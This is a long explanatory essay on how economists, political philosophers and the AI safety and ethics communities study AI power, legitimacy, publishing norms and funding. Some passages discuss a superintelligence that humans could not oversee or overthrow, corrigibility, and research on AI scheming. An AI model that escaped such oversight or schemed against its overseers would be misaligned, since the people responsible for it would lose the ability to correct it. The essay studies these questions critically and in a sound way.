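Other social scientists had studied technology's effects on power and work long before 2015, but economists were probably the first to produce a large formal literature on AI that could replace nearly all human work. Their models made this easier, because an economist can set the elasticity at 1.25 and calculate the consequences without believing that 1.25 is right. Anthropologists can't do fieldwork in an economy that doesn't exist, and historians may reasonably doubt that any past case is similar enough.

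Hanson's experience suggests that models alone were not enough to draw economists to the subject. He had been writing about machine intelligence for years before Nordhaus, but far fewer economists followed him. Joseph Stiglitz wrote about AI and income distribution with Korinek for the 2017 conference, and his reputation, like those of Nordhaus and Aghion, made the topic safer for others. But AI improved greatly between Hanson's early work and 2017, so many economists might have taken up the subject anyway.

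The NBER also gave economists somewhere to meet. Shane Greenstein founded its initiative on the digital economy with money from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, and Microsoft now helps fund it. The conferences assigned topics, paired papers with critics and published the results, so economists who knew about taxation or antitrust could contribute without first becoming AI specialists.

Korinek did more than most to connect this work with the AI research communities. He has studied transformative AI for about a decade and co-wrote both the survey and the research agenda. He and Katya Klinova also published guidelines at AIES, the AI ethics conference, to help developers judge how their products would affect workers. "Aligned with Whom?", which he wrote with Avital Balwit, distinguishes aligning an AI system with its operator from aligning it with society. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues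 also came out of these connections, since economists from several universities wrote it with researchers at METR and Epoch AI.

By July 2026 Korinek was on leave at Anthropic, and the chief economists of Anthropic and OpenAI had both signed "We Must Act Now", as Lichtenberg (2026) reports. Such ties can give economists access to data that only the companies have, including how much computing power AI systems use for research. They also mean some of the people estimating AI's effects work for firms with a stake in the results. Britain's new AI Economics Institute could offer an alternative. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson chairs the institute, and more than thirty firms have agreed to share data on how they use AI at work.

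### What the models leave out

In most growth models, the government and its protection of property are fixed. Economists can use these models to show that wages fall and profits rise, but not whether the people who receive the profits will use the money to change the rules. Cunningham and colleagues discuss political elites who might use a sudden advantage to capture institutions, and they worry about one company or country gaining capabilities far beyond everyone else's, but their equations include neither possibility.

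Some economists have written about AI and power. In the NBER volume, Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton model countries that buy AI from foreign monopolies. Workers there can lose their jobs and pay high prices, so AI that raises productivity may still leave the country worse off. Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue that AI could make central planning more efficient than markets by collecting knowledge that only people on the spot used to have, and they warn that this could concentrate power. Korinek and Stephanie Bell argue that inequality and the erosion of democracy could reinforce each other.

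Acemoglu thinks economists should pay more attention to corporate power. In a recent essay about misaligned AI, he asks "Which humans? Whose objectives?" (quoted in Gans 2026, *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*), as many researchers in AI ethics would. Yet Acemoglu's own productivity forecast leaves out politics. That is defensible in an estimate of how much firms will save over ten years, but it would be a serious gap in a model of an economy that no longer needs workers.

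Acemoglu's earlier work with the political scientist James Robinson could fill part of the gap. They argued in 2006 that elites often extend the vote because they fear revolt, and because people are unlikely to believe a promise to share wealth that elites could withdraw once the danger has passed. The automated police and armed forces that Kulveit and colleagues describe could weaken that pressure. An economist could include this in a growth model in which wages fall towards zero, and work out when a government would keep paying its citizens an income.

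## Political philosophers on AI power and legitimacy

Political philosophers contribute to the study of harm from AI mainly by asking who may use it to rule other people, and by what right. For example, a government that no longer needed its citizens' work might still pay them a generous income. An economist could estimate how long the government would find this worthwhile, while political philosophers ask whether the arrangement would wrong the citizens even if the payments never stopped.

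The hospitals' triage model raises this question on a small scale. Suppose the supplier corrects the model so that it ranks every group of patients accurately and saves more lives than the nurses did. Someone still had to decide how to weigh severe pain against a small risk of death. If the supplier's engineers decided this and no patient, doctor or health minister can change it, many political philosophers would say the patients still have grounds for complaint.

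### Legitimacy, authority and domination

Authority is the right to rule. A gang that controls a town may get its way, but it has no such right. Legitimacy has a descriptive and a normative sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that the sociologist Max Weber called a regime legitimate if people believed in it, whereas most philosophers mean that its power is actually justified. A company whose users trust it could therefore be legitimate in Weber's sense but not in the philosophers' sense.

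*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense. On this account, people recognise authority when decisions come with reasons, have an identifiable author and can be reconsidered. An opaque system run by a private company may offer none of these, even if it decides correctly, and the result is "governance by no one". The paper also applies this to government agencies, since automating their decisions can weaken appeals and public participation.

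Seth Lazar uses the words slightly differently. In his work, "legitimacy" means following proper procedures, and "authority" means having the right to be in charge. The distinction is useful because a ruler can follow every procedure and still have no right to rule.

Domination is a term from republican political theory. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary if the person subject to it has no control over it, even if it is neither capricious nor unkind. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, repeats Pettit's example of a horse whose rider lets it wander where it likes. The horse isn't free, because the rider can pull the reins at any moment. Interference can also occur without injustice. *Digital Domination* (2025) gives the example of a train passenger who unknowingly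 takes someone else's favourite seat.

### Why good decisions may not be enough

Pettit's and Lazar's ideas can be combined into an argument that AI can wrong people even when it decides well:

1. Whoever controls an AI system that settles what people can know, have or do has power over them.
2. If people can't contest that power, its holder dominates them, even if every decision is good.
3. If people haven't authorised that power, they lack an equal say in the rules they live under.
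4. Domination and the lack of an equal say are wrongs in themselves.
5. Under some AI systems, people can neither contest nor authorise the power over them.

It follows that some AI systems wrong the people they govern even when their decisions are good.

Lazar (2024) argues in *Automatic Authorities* that AI gives some people power over others. A bank whose software disables a borrower's car after a missed payment has more power over her than one that has to send a debt collector. Small effects can also add up. A company that shifts each voter's opinion by a fraction of a per cent has little power over any one of them, but may have a great deal over an evenly divided electorate.

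Safety measures can also be exercises of power. When an image generator refuses to draw a celebrity's face, its developer has removed an option from millions of people. Lazar accepts that such refusals partly serve to align the model with human values, but points out that they also govern its users. This makes an AI safety researcher's work of writing refusal rules close to lawmaking.

Lazar thinks power of this kind is justified only if it serves good ends, follows proper procedures and belongs to people with the authority to hold it. In *Lecture I*, Lazar (2024) applies these tests to the Facebook Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Its rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but it exists because Facebook decided to create it. Lazar concludes that the board has no authority to govern, because authority has to come from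 the people subject to the power, through democratic procedures.

Lazar's other example is from the COVID-19 pandemic. Google and Apple chose a design for contact-tracing apps that protected privacy but prevented the apps from supporting the work of human contact tracers. Lazar leaves open whether they struck the right balance, but he objects that the decision belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries.

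Older theories of authority are mostly about when a state may coerce people and when people must obey. To show what these theories leave out, Lazar imagines Pre-Emptopolis, a virtual world whose software makes forbidden acts impossible. Nobody there can disobey, so its designers need no threats and issue no laws. They still decide how everyone lives, and Lazar thinks they need a right to do so.

The most disputed step is the claim that domination is a wrong in itself, which Lazar doesn't accept in Pettit's form. He thinks nobody could remove every possibility of domination, or should try to. He relies instead on the risk of unjustified interference, equality between people and a community's ability to govern itself. Pettit would consider the subjects of a perfectly reliable AI ruler unfree because it could interfere with them. On Lazar's view, the objection that they are unfree would lose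 most of its force, but they would still have no equal part in governing themselves.

People can contest or authorise some AI systems much more than others. A patient who can appeal a triage model's decision to a doctor, and vote for the government that regulates the model, has some control over it. The argument therefore counts against particular arrangements, not against automated decisions in general. Lazar even considers some algorithmic power morally necessary, because online platforms shape how their users treat one another and a badly designed platform lets the strong prey on the weak.

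### Whether results can justify power

Instrumentalists deny that a lack of control is a wrong in itself. In *Democracy is not intrinsically just*, Arneson (2004) holds that people have a right to political power only to the extent that giving it to them produces the best consequences overall. He thinks claiming an equal say by birth is as mistaken as claiming a throne by birth.

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that citizens have a right to competent government, much as defendants have a right to a fair trial. He favours epistocracy, in which political power depends on knowledge. He also doubts that the vote protects anyone's freedom. If everyone else in the country decided to interfere with him, he writes, his political rights would give him no more protection than "a bucket provides against a flood". He sees no clear reason for republicans to prefer democracy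 to epistocracy.

Neither philosopher was writing about AI, but Arneson's principle easily extends to it. If a model consistently governed better than elected politicians, the principle would support giving it power.

In a comment on Econlib (2011), Brennan distinguished the claim that expertise entitles someone to power from the claim that incompetence disqualifies them. He relies on the second claim, which doesn't give anyone the right to rule. So on his view, even a thoroughly incompetent electorate would not give an AI company the right to govern.

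David Estlund replies to arguments for rule by experts that knowing best doesn't make someone the boss. A dietitian may know what her neighbour should eat without having any right to control his meals. Moraro (2018), in *Against Epistocracy*, objects that Brennan confuses competence with trustworthiness. This objection is particularly strong for AI, since a main worry in AI safety is a highly competent system that pursues the wrong goals. Cristina Lafont adds that democracy treats each citizen as someone to whom others owe a justification, not just as a source of information about the right answer.

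These replies show that good results aren't the only thing that matters, but they leave open whether results can sometimes outweigh other concerns. Lazar accepts that a grave emergency can justify unaccountable power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a harder case, in which a danger such as climate change threatens many lives, the evidence about what to do is strong, and democracies fail to act. Instrumentalists would still need evidence that an AI ruler would keep producing good results once people could no longer remove it, and nobody has such evidence.

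Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. Suppose parents who decide alone take a feverish child to hospital at the right time in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 90 per cent for parents who follow a model's advice. Raz's test would favour following the model on that question, but those results would not justify letting it decide how the parents vote or raise the child.

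### AI that could replace human rulers

Lazar's examples and those in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* mostly concern present systems, through which executives and officials hold power. Other philosophers consider AI that would hold power itself. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky remarked that, if people were lucky, intelligent machines might keep them as pets. Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that even this lucky outcome would be a disaster. Luck sets out his reasoning as follows:

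1. People should want to be free.
2. If so, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. A friendly superintelligent AI would dominate them, because it could interfere in their choices and they could not control it.

Sparrow concludes that people should not want even a benevolent superintelligence to exist. He argues that having the AI consult people before acting would not solve the problem, because the ultimate check on a government is its citizens' ability to overthrow it, and people probably couldn't overthrow a superintelligence. If he is right, AI safety researchers could succeed in making AI benevolent and still leave humanity unfree.

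Luck objects that the same reasoning would give people grounds to hope that God doesn't exist, since a benevolent God could also interfere without their control. He also imagines a decadent future humanity that sets out to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. He argues that a friendly AI that could stop this would be better than one that couldn't, even though it would dominate people. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with somebody interfering for the right reasons, just as children should have as much freedom as good parenting allows.

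Luck's examples show that the benefits of some domination could outweigh its downsides, which is compatible with Sparrow's claim that domination has downsides. They don't explain how people would know that a much more intelligent ruler was acting for the right reasons. Parents' power is also limited, because they answer to courts and relatives and their children grow up. Luck himself isn't confident that a superintelligent AI would be a suitable ruler.

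Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume that rulers and ruled think in roughly comparable ways. Central bankers know more about interest rates than most citizens, but a legislature can still follow their explanations, judge their record and take away their powers. A superintelligent authority would understand the legislature far better than the legislature understood it.

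Rost tests such an authority on six requirements and finds structural failures in four. He thinks better institutions might fix two of these by limiting the authority's remit and making the arrangement resilient. He thinks the other two need new political theory, because the authority couldn't give citizens reasons they can understand, and citizens would be dominated by something permanently more capable than they are. He also finds that safeguards that normally work independently would weaken together, because they all depend on people's capacity for oversight. A complexity scientist would recognise this as a shared point of failure, like a faulty model that twenty hospitals use. Much of the result follows from Rost's assumption that the authority would be radically more capable than people, and he doesn't claim to show that anyone will build it.

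Rost's requirements include corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it or shut it down. AI safety researchers already work on corrigibility, which he calls the technical counterpart of a constitutional limit on government. A political philosopher would add that it matters who has this control. If only the developer can shut the system down, the public may escape domination by the system but still be dominated by the developer.

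### How people might authorise AI

If authority has to come from the governed, people who disagree about values need some way to grant it. In "Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment" (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued that developers should look for principles that people with different values could accept as fair, rather than for the true moral theory, because people will go on disagreeing about which theory is true. In "Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence" (2022), he argued that AI now belongs to what John Rawls called the basic structure of society, the main institutions that shape people's prospects, and that citizens can therefore demand a public justification for it.

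One of Gabriel's suggestions was Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own position in society. Laura Weidinger, Gabriel and colleagues tested this with about 2,500 people in a 2023 study. Participants played a game in which an AI assistant could help members of a group harvest trees, and some chose the assistant's rule before learning their own position in the group. They were more likely than the others to choose a rule that helped the worst-off player. The study turned a philosophical idea into a method for choosing an AI system's principles, but what participants accept in a game doesn't show that a population would consent to a real system.

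The democratic theorist Hélène Landemore argues that many people with diverse perspectives can make better decisions than a small group of experts. If so, the instrumentalist case may favour democracy. Rost notes that her argument assumes a shared human way of thinking and may not extend to comparisons with a superintelligence. Landemore favours assemblies of citizens chosen by lot, and she has explored how AI could help much larger groups deliberate, for instance by translating and summarising what people say, which would support self-government without replacing it.

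Danielle Allen, a political theorist at Harvard, is more concerned with how the direction of AI development affects the distribution of power. "How AI Fails Us" (2021), which she co-wrote, criticised the pursuit of autonomous machines that match or surpass people, arguing that this goal tends to centralise power. It favoured technology that helps many different communities cooperate. In her later work on governing AI, Allen calls for "power-sharing liberalism", in which no group monopolises decisions. Landemore's and Allen's proposals mostly concern AI that people still control, but both are relevant to whether anyone should try to build AI to replace human rulers.

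The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University has brought philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists together in a project on AI and democratic freedoms. The project's best-known essay is "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to spread slowly enough for people to stay in control, and they warn that restricting powerful models to a few developers would concentrate power. If they are right, the authority of companies and states is a much more urgent question than rule by machines.

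Gabriel, Lazar and Korinek are among the listed contributors to a series of essays on a new social contract for AGI. The series starts from the idea that people exchange work and taxes for income, security and a stake in the economy, and that this bargain may fail once machines do most of the work. Its suggested remedies include new taxes, stronger safety nets and limited economic rights for AI systems. In philosophy, a social contract is meant to explain why a government has the right to rule, so higher payments alone would not repair it.

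### What AI companies have adopted

The clearest case of democratic ideas changing a technical method is Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a language model. Anthropic trains its models partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. It ran the project with the Collective Intelligence Project, whose co-founder Divya Siddarth had written "How AI Fails Us" with Allen and others. Only about half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's own. The public put more emphasis on balanced information and accessibility for people with disabilities.

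The project also shows how much control a company can keep while consulting the public. Anthropic and its partner decided whom to ask, which duplicate or irrelevant proposals to remove, how much agreement a principle needed, and how to turn the results into training instructions. Proposals about whether the common good should come before individual liberty didn't make the final list because they divided the participants, although voters and legislatures exist largely to settle such questions.

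Anthropic added a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution for Claude 3, released in 2024, and credited the project, but it did not adopt the public's constitution for its commercial models. OpenAI later surveyed more than 1,000 people in several countries about how its models should behave, and changed some of its published rules as a result in 2025. Both companies could have ignored the answers. On Lazar's account, this kind of consultation may improve a company's rules but can't give it authority, for the same reason that Facebook couldn't create authority by setting up a board.

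These ideas have had less visible influence on official safety documents. The EU's Code of Practice lists loss of control among its four specified systemic risks, but not unauthorised rule by a company.

Company policy has moved a little further. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 tells the model not to help anyone seize power illegitimately. Its tests of legitimacy are whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to checks, and whether the people seeking it act openly. Lazar and Pettit ask similar questions, though that doesn't prove their work was the source. The document also says that Claude should give special weight to Anthropic's decisions about overseeing it because current laws and norms make Anthropic responsible for the model, not because the company has any special wisdom. This only partly answers the question of who has the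 right to decide, because the law makes every manufacturer responsible for its products without giving it a right to govern the people who use them.

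## Status, publication and careers

The communities that study structural risk from AI disagree about what counts as good work, where to publish it and who can judge it. A sociologist may be promoted for a journal article that no one in AI safety reads, and a forum post widely read in AI safety may not help its author get a university job. These disagreements matter because a philosopher's argument can change how a company trains its models only if people at the company read it and think it is good work.

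### How each community decides whose work counts

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, information scholar Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues study AI safety as an "epistemic culture", a sociologist's term for the shared habits by which a group of experts produces and accepts knowledge. They analyse how online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions hold the community together. They describe one community in detail and say little about AI ethics, so their study can't show whether AI safety is more closed than other fields.

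The forums serve many of the purposes that journals serve in other fields. LessWrong is open to almost anyone, but its offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, accepts contributions only from people its moderators consider experts. Valenzuela and Harding report that Ahmed told the 2023 Stanford workshop that this makes it a surrogate for a journal. According to Transformer, working on alignment for a living is not enough to qualify, and prospective members must earn "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong.

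Unlike a journal's referees, who judge one manuscript, the moderators therefore judge a person's record. Members can post a half-finished idea and get detailed criticism within days, which few journals can offer. But a political scientist who has written one excellent paper on AI would have to spend months writing for LessWrong's readers before she could join, and her department would give her no credit for it.

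Forecasting is another way to build a reputation. On sites such as Metaculus, people put probabilities on future events, and a good record can earn respect for someone without a degree. Ahmed found that forecasts also help to recruit researchers, especially when AI improves faster than people had predicted. The method suits questions with a clear answer by a fixed date. A forecast that a model will pass a certain exam by 2028 is much easier to score than one that citizens will have lost influence over their government.

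Ahmed considered research the most important of the four and prizes the least. She and her colleagues also studied alignment researchers' daily work and found that the researchers valued contributions to building the field but didn't agree on how to measure progress. In a field without an agreed measure, the opinions of a few well-known people probably have more influence on what everyone else reads.

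Publishing in AI ethics is more conventional. The FAccT and AIES conferences have annual deadlines, peer review and published proceedings. Computer science departments count a paper at a selective conference as a full publication, but sociology and law departments often don't. FAccT has therefore let authors publish only an abstract in the proceedings, so that they can submit the full paper to a journal.

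Social science journals can be very slow. Bo-Christer Björk and David Solomon found in 2013 that papers in business and economics took about 18 months on average to go from submission to publication, twice as long as papers in chemistry. Anthropologists and historians often need a book to get a permanent post, and a book takes years. Economists avoid some of the delay by circulating working papers, and one by a well-known economist may be influential long before a journal accepts it.

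Many AI safety researchers see little reason to wait for academic publication. Transformer reports that David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked some of those outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, adds that someone who expects AGI within two years may feel there is no time to write papers. Such a person would be a difficult co-author for a sociologist who needs a journal article for promotion, even if they agreed about everything else.

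### Whether technical work ranks above social science

Many social scientists and critics of the industry believe that technical researchers look down on their work. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* introduces the journal issue in which Ahmed's study appeared, and quotes the issue's editors' claim that power over how people discuss the AI industry "cannot be named inside of computer science". That is an exaggeration, since FAccT, which published "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", belongs to the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists.

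Carla Zoe Cremer co-wrote a paper that criticised research on existential risk and argued for more democracy in the field. In *Democratising Risk*, a forum post about the paper's reception, she says that reviewers demanded an "unbelievably high" standard of proof, although the field had adopted less political ideas with almost no peer-reviewed support. She may well be right, but reviewers may also have objected to weaknesses in the paper. Someone could test whether reviewers hold political papers to a higher standard by sending them two versions of a paper with equally strong evidence, one with a political conclusion and one without.

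In Bo and colleagues' survey, researchers with technical backgrounds tended to value studies of people less. This is better evidence than either complaint, but the survey measured what people think rather than who gets jobs or influence.

The leadership of the *International AI Safety Report* gives some indication of which disciplines have influence. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, is a computer scientist, as are most of the senior advisers to the first full edition. The advisers also included the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, the sociologist Alondra Nelson and the political scientist Helen Margetts. A report on what AI systems can do needs many computer scientists, so their majority doesn't prove that other disciplines are held in lower regard. The outcomes of disagreements between economists and engineers over the text would be better evidence of influence.

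Training places probably lean further towards technical work. The best-known programme, MATS, pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, mostly on technical projects, though it also takes people who work on governance. Applications have risen about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. AI companies don't publish staff figures by discipline. They employ philosophers and economists, some in prominent positions, but it is hard to tell from a few well-known names how many social scientists a company hires or whether they can delay a product.

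"The Superiority of Economists" (2015), by the sociologist Marion Fourcade and two co-authors, compared citations between leading journals over the decade from 2000. Articles in the main American political science journal cited the top 25 economics journals more than five times as often as articles in the main economics journal cited the top 25 political science journals. The paper also reported a survey in which 57 per cent of American economics professors disagreed that interdisciplinary knowledge is generally better than knowledge from one discipline. Economics was the only field surveyed where a majority disagreed.

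Anyone could count citations between AI safety and sociology in the same way. The closest evidence, from Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, compares safety with ethics and does not fit the pattern in economics. Few papers in either field discuss the other, but safety papers are more likely to connect the two fields' concerns, and ethics papers are more likely to include attempts to discredit the other field. The comparison examined what papers discuss and did not count citations between the fields.

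This evidence suggests that a field's status depends more on its methods than on whether it studies machines or people. Economists, who write equations and work with large datasets, have found it easier than sociologists or anthropologists to be heard in AI research. Fourcade describes a similar hierarchy within the social sciences that long predates AI safety.

### The opposite complaint

Technical researchers can reply that social scientists dismiss their work too, particularly when it concerns systems that don't exist yet. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) review the literature on existential risk from AI and criticise its speculative assumptions. They want researchers to focus less on worst-case consequences and more on how organisations use AI now, because any future will develop from current uses.

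It is fair to ask what a forecast assumes, but being speculative isn't a good enough reason to reject it, because people can't wait for evidence of a disaster they wouldn't survive. Social scientists and philosophers speculate too. Seth Lazar's Pre-Emptopolis, for example, is imaginary but still a useful way to think about power.

Academics outside the social sciences have shared this suspicion. Naomi Saphra, who studies how models work internally, told the publication Transformer that many academics used to see the AI safety community as people "trying to recruit you to their religion". She says safety is now a very popular topic among computer science students.

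One possible justification for giving technical work higher status is that few people can do it. This was more convincing when hardly anyone wanted to. Programmes such as MATS now turn most applicants away, though experienced researchers may still be scarce. Even where skills are scarce, that is a better reason to pay people well than to let them decide which harms matter.

The second argument is that other people can check technical results. An engineer can check a benchmark score by running the test again, but a reader can't check an ethnographer's account by repeating two years of fieldwork. This is a real advantage where it applies. But Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that alignment researchers often need to show that a system will never do something, even when someone tries to make it. No finite set of tests can establish that for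 a general-purpose model.

In Navaie's pilot study of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or external red-teaming of its central claim. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of papers that cite such checks runs from 0 to 28 per cent, and Navaie concludes that the practice can't be common. The sample is tiny, and he coded all ten papers himself. The measure is also harsh, because others usually replicate a study after it comes out, so the original paper can't cite them. It would be fairer to look at whether anyone checked each paper's central claim in the two or three years after publication.

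Outside checks matter because a close community can share a bias. In 2025, the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield and co-authors compared research on "scheming" by AI systems with 1970s studies in which psychologists believed they had taught apes to use language. They noted that a small, overlapping group of people had written most of the scheming papers, and that people who fear dangerous AI may be too quick to see it. Someone trained in animal behaviour or psychology could recognise that mistake more easily than another engineer, so AI safety can benefit here from lower-ranked disciplines.

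### What crossing disciplines costs

Researchers who combine fields run a measurable risk. In 2016, the biologist Lindell Bromham and two co-authors published an analysis of 18,476 proposals submitted over five years to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme. Applicants had stated which fields their project belonged to and in what proportions. Bromham's team gave a proposal a higher score the more evenly it was spread across its fields and the further apart those fields were. A project joining physics to sociology, for example, scored higher than one joining two branches of physics.

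The higher a proposal's score for interdisciplinarity, the less likely it was to win funding, even after adjusting for the main field, the type of university and the number of collaborators. The data did not show whether the broader proposals were as good as the others. Reviewers may have marked down good projects because each understood only part of them, or it may simply be harder to write a good proposal across distant fields. Either way, a researcher considering such a project faces lower odds of funding.

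The sociologist Erin Leahey and two co-authors (2017) studied almost 900 scientists at American research centres and found that those who did more interdisciplinary work published fewer papers but received more citations. They measured how interdisciplinary each of the scientists' roughly 32,000 articles was by counting the disciplines its references came from and assessing how different those disciplines were. They suggest that scientists publish less because it takes longer to learn another field's ideas and work with its members, and because interdisciplinary papers may be harder to publish in journals. All the scientists belonged to research centres, many of which exist to bring disciplines together, so the drop in output could be larger for someone working alone in an ordinary department.

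The drawbacks of interdisciplinary work also appear before the benefits. A committee hiring a 32-year-old can see that she has four papers and her rival has seven, but her extra citations may take another five years to accumulate. Established professors can wait that long. The people with the most time to learn a second discipline are usually those whose careers would suffer most from publishing less, and economics hiring committees don't accept an Alignment Forum post in place of a journal article.

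### When the models change faster than the studies

A further problem for research on how people use AI is that written tests don't measure practical skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models help beginners do the laboratory work involved in making a virus. Models do well on written biology tests, but these can't show whether someone can keep cells alive in a dish.

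The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025, without instructions or human help. The main measure was how many of them completed the three central tasks out of five: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

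| Share completing the three central tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, and the models made no significant difference. But only nine people completed all three tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of success, such a trial would have had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

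The models changed even during the trial. Participants got access to GPT-5 after six of the eight weeks, and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. Hong and colleagues finished their paper on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session, which is quick for a trial of this size. By then, people were using newer models. If the paper had taken another 18 months to be published, the delay Björk and Solomon found in economics, it would have come out two years after the trial.

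This trial therefore can't show whether today's models help beginners make a virus. Hong and colleagues also warn against using it to estimate the worst-case risk from the most advanced models. A company would be wrong to cite it as proof that its latest model is safe. A critic would also be wrong to cite today's models' higher benchmark scores as proof that the result has reversed, because the trial showed that such scores can poorly predict what beginners manage at a laboratory bench.

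Parts of the study will stay useful for longer. The results for the internet-only group don't depend on any model, and another team could repeat the trial with the same tasks and a better estimate of how many people to recruit. Hong and colleagues also put "Mid-2025" in the title, so readers should see that the findings are tied to that time.

Speed still gives technical work an advantage in status. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months in AI is like "three years in the rest of the world". Someone who tests a new model can have results within days, while officials are still deciding how to respond to it. Anyone who dislikes a slower study's findings can call it out of date.

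That objection applies less to research on institutions. If a study shows that hospitals short of money stop checking a triage model's recommendations, the finding won't become outdated when the supplier releases a new version. Journal review can also be quick. *AI going rogue?* went from submission to acceptance in 97 days, about the same time as Hobbhahn's fastest conferences.

### arXiv's rule on reviews and position papers

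Researchers in computer science usually avoid delay by posting their papers on arXiv, a free server for papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would consider review articles (which summarise existing research) and position papers (which argue for a view) only after a journal or conference had accepted them.

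arXiv explained that language models had made such papers quick and easy to write, and that it was receiving hundreds of reviews a month, as 404 Media reported. Many were little more than annotated bibliographies, according to The Decoder, and the volunteer moderators couldn't cope. arXiv also said that this wasn't formally a new rule. It had never officially accepted either kind of paper, though moderators had let them in at their discretion. Research papers on the social effects of technology are still welcome.

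*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) estimates that the rule would keep out nearly 50 per cent of papers in the Computers and Society category, but only 3 per cent of those in Computer Vision. Reviews contain more machine-written text than other papers, but there were only about 12,000 reviews in computer science in 2025, compared with 141,000 other papers, so the rule removes a small part of the moderators' work. This assumes that every paper takes the same time to moderate, but a review may take longer because it contains no new result to look at.

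Work that joins several disciplines is often a review or an argument, because somebody has to explain one field to another before they can run a study together. Kulveit and colleagues' "Gradual Disempowerment" appeared on arXiv in January 2025, and a leading machine learning conference later published a version as a position paper. arXiv's moderators might well have classed it as one too. Under the rule that such papers must be accepted by a journal or conference before they are posted, readers would have had to wait for the conference's decision. The rule would delay a paper like this by some months, but a paper that referees in any single field find hard to place might not appear at all.

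*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) makes a more theoretical objection, which is that a server that requires peer review takes on the referees' mistakes as well as their judgement. Suppose that AI systems give the wrong answer to some question, that careful researchers get it right 90 per cent of the time, and that everybody else repeats what the AI told them. If the server accepts every paper, most will have the right answer as long as fewer than 44 per cent of submissions come from people repeating the AI. If referees also rely on AI and accept only half the papers that disagree with it, that limit falls to about 26 per cent.

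In this comparison, the share of papers that repeat AI output is fixed, but arXiv wants to reduce it. If referees reject enough machine-written review articles, the remaining literature could be more accurate even though it has lost some good dissenting papers. That depends on how well referees can tell the two apart, which may be hardest with papers outside their own discipline.

Researchers can post their papers in places other than arXiv. The Stanford Digital Repository has invited the university's computer scientists to deposit reviews and position papers there. SocArXiv, a server for the social sciences, also has trouble with machine-written papers, and its AI policy is meant to keep out "slop" without spending too long on each submission (Cohen, 2026). AI safety researchers can also post on their own forums. arXiv's rule is likely to be hardest on people who have none of these options,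 such as a law lecturer at a small university who wants computer scientists to read her argument and has relied on arXiv to reach them.

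## Two funding cultures

AI safety and AI ethics organisations mostly get their grants from different foundations. The main safety funders compare problems to find where another dollar would do the most good. The foundations that support much of AI ethics start with the people a technology affects and fund organisations that represent them. Researchers who want to combine the two fields have to persuade both kinds of funder, or find one of the few that already support both.

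### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, and its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million to $157 million in a year.

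The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) advises Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, on which grants to make. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommendations. An outside count, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, puts AI's share at 86 per cent. The Future of Life Institute also makes grants, largely with money from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, who gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021.

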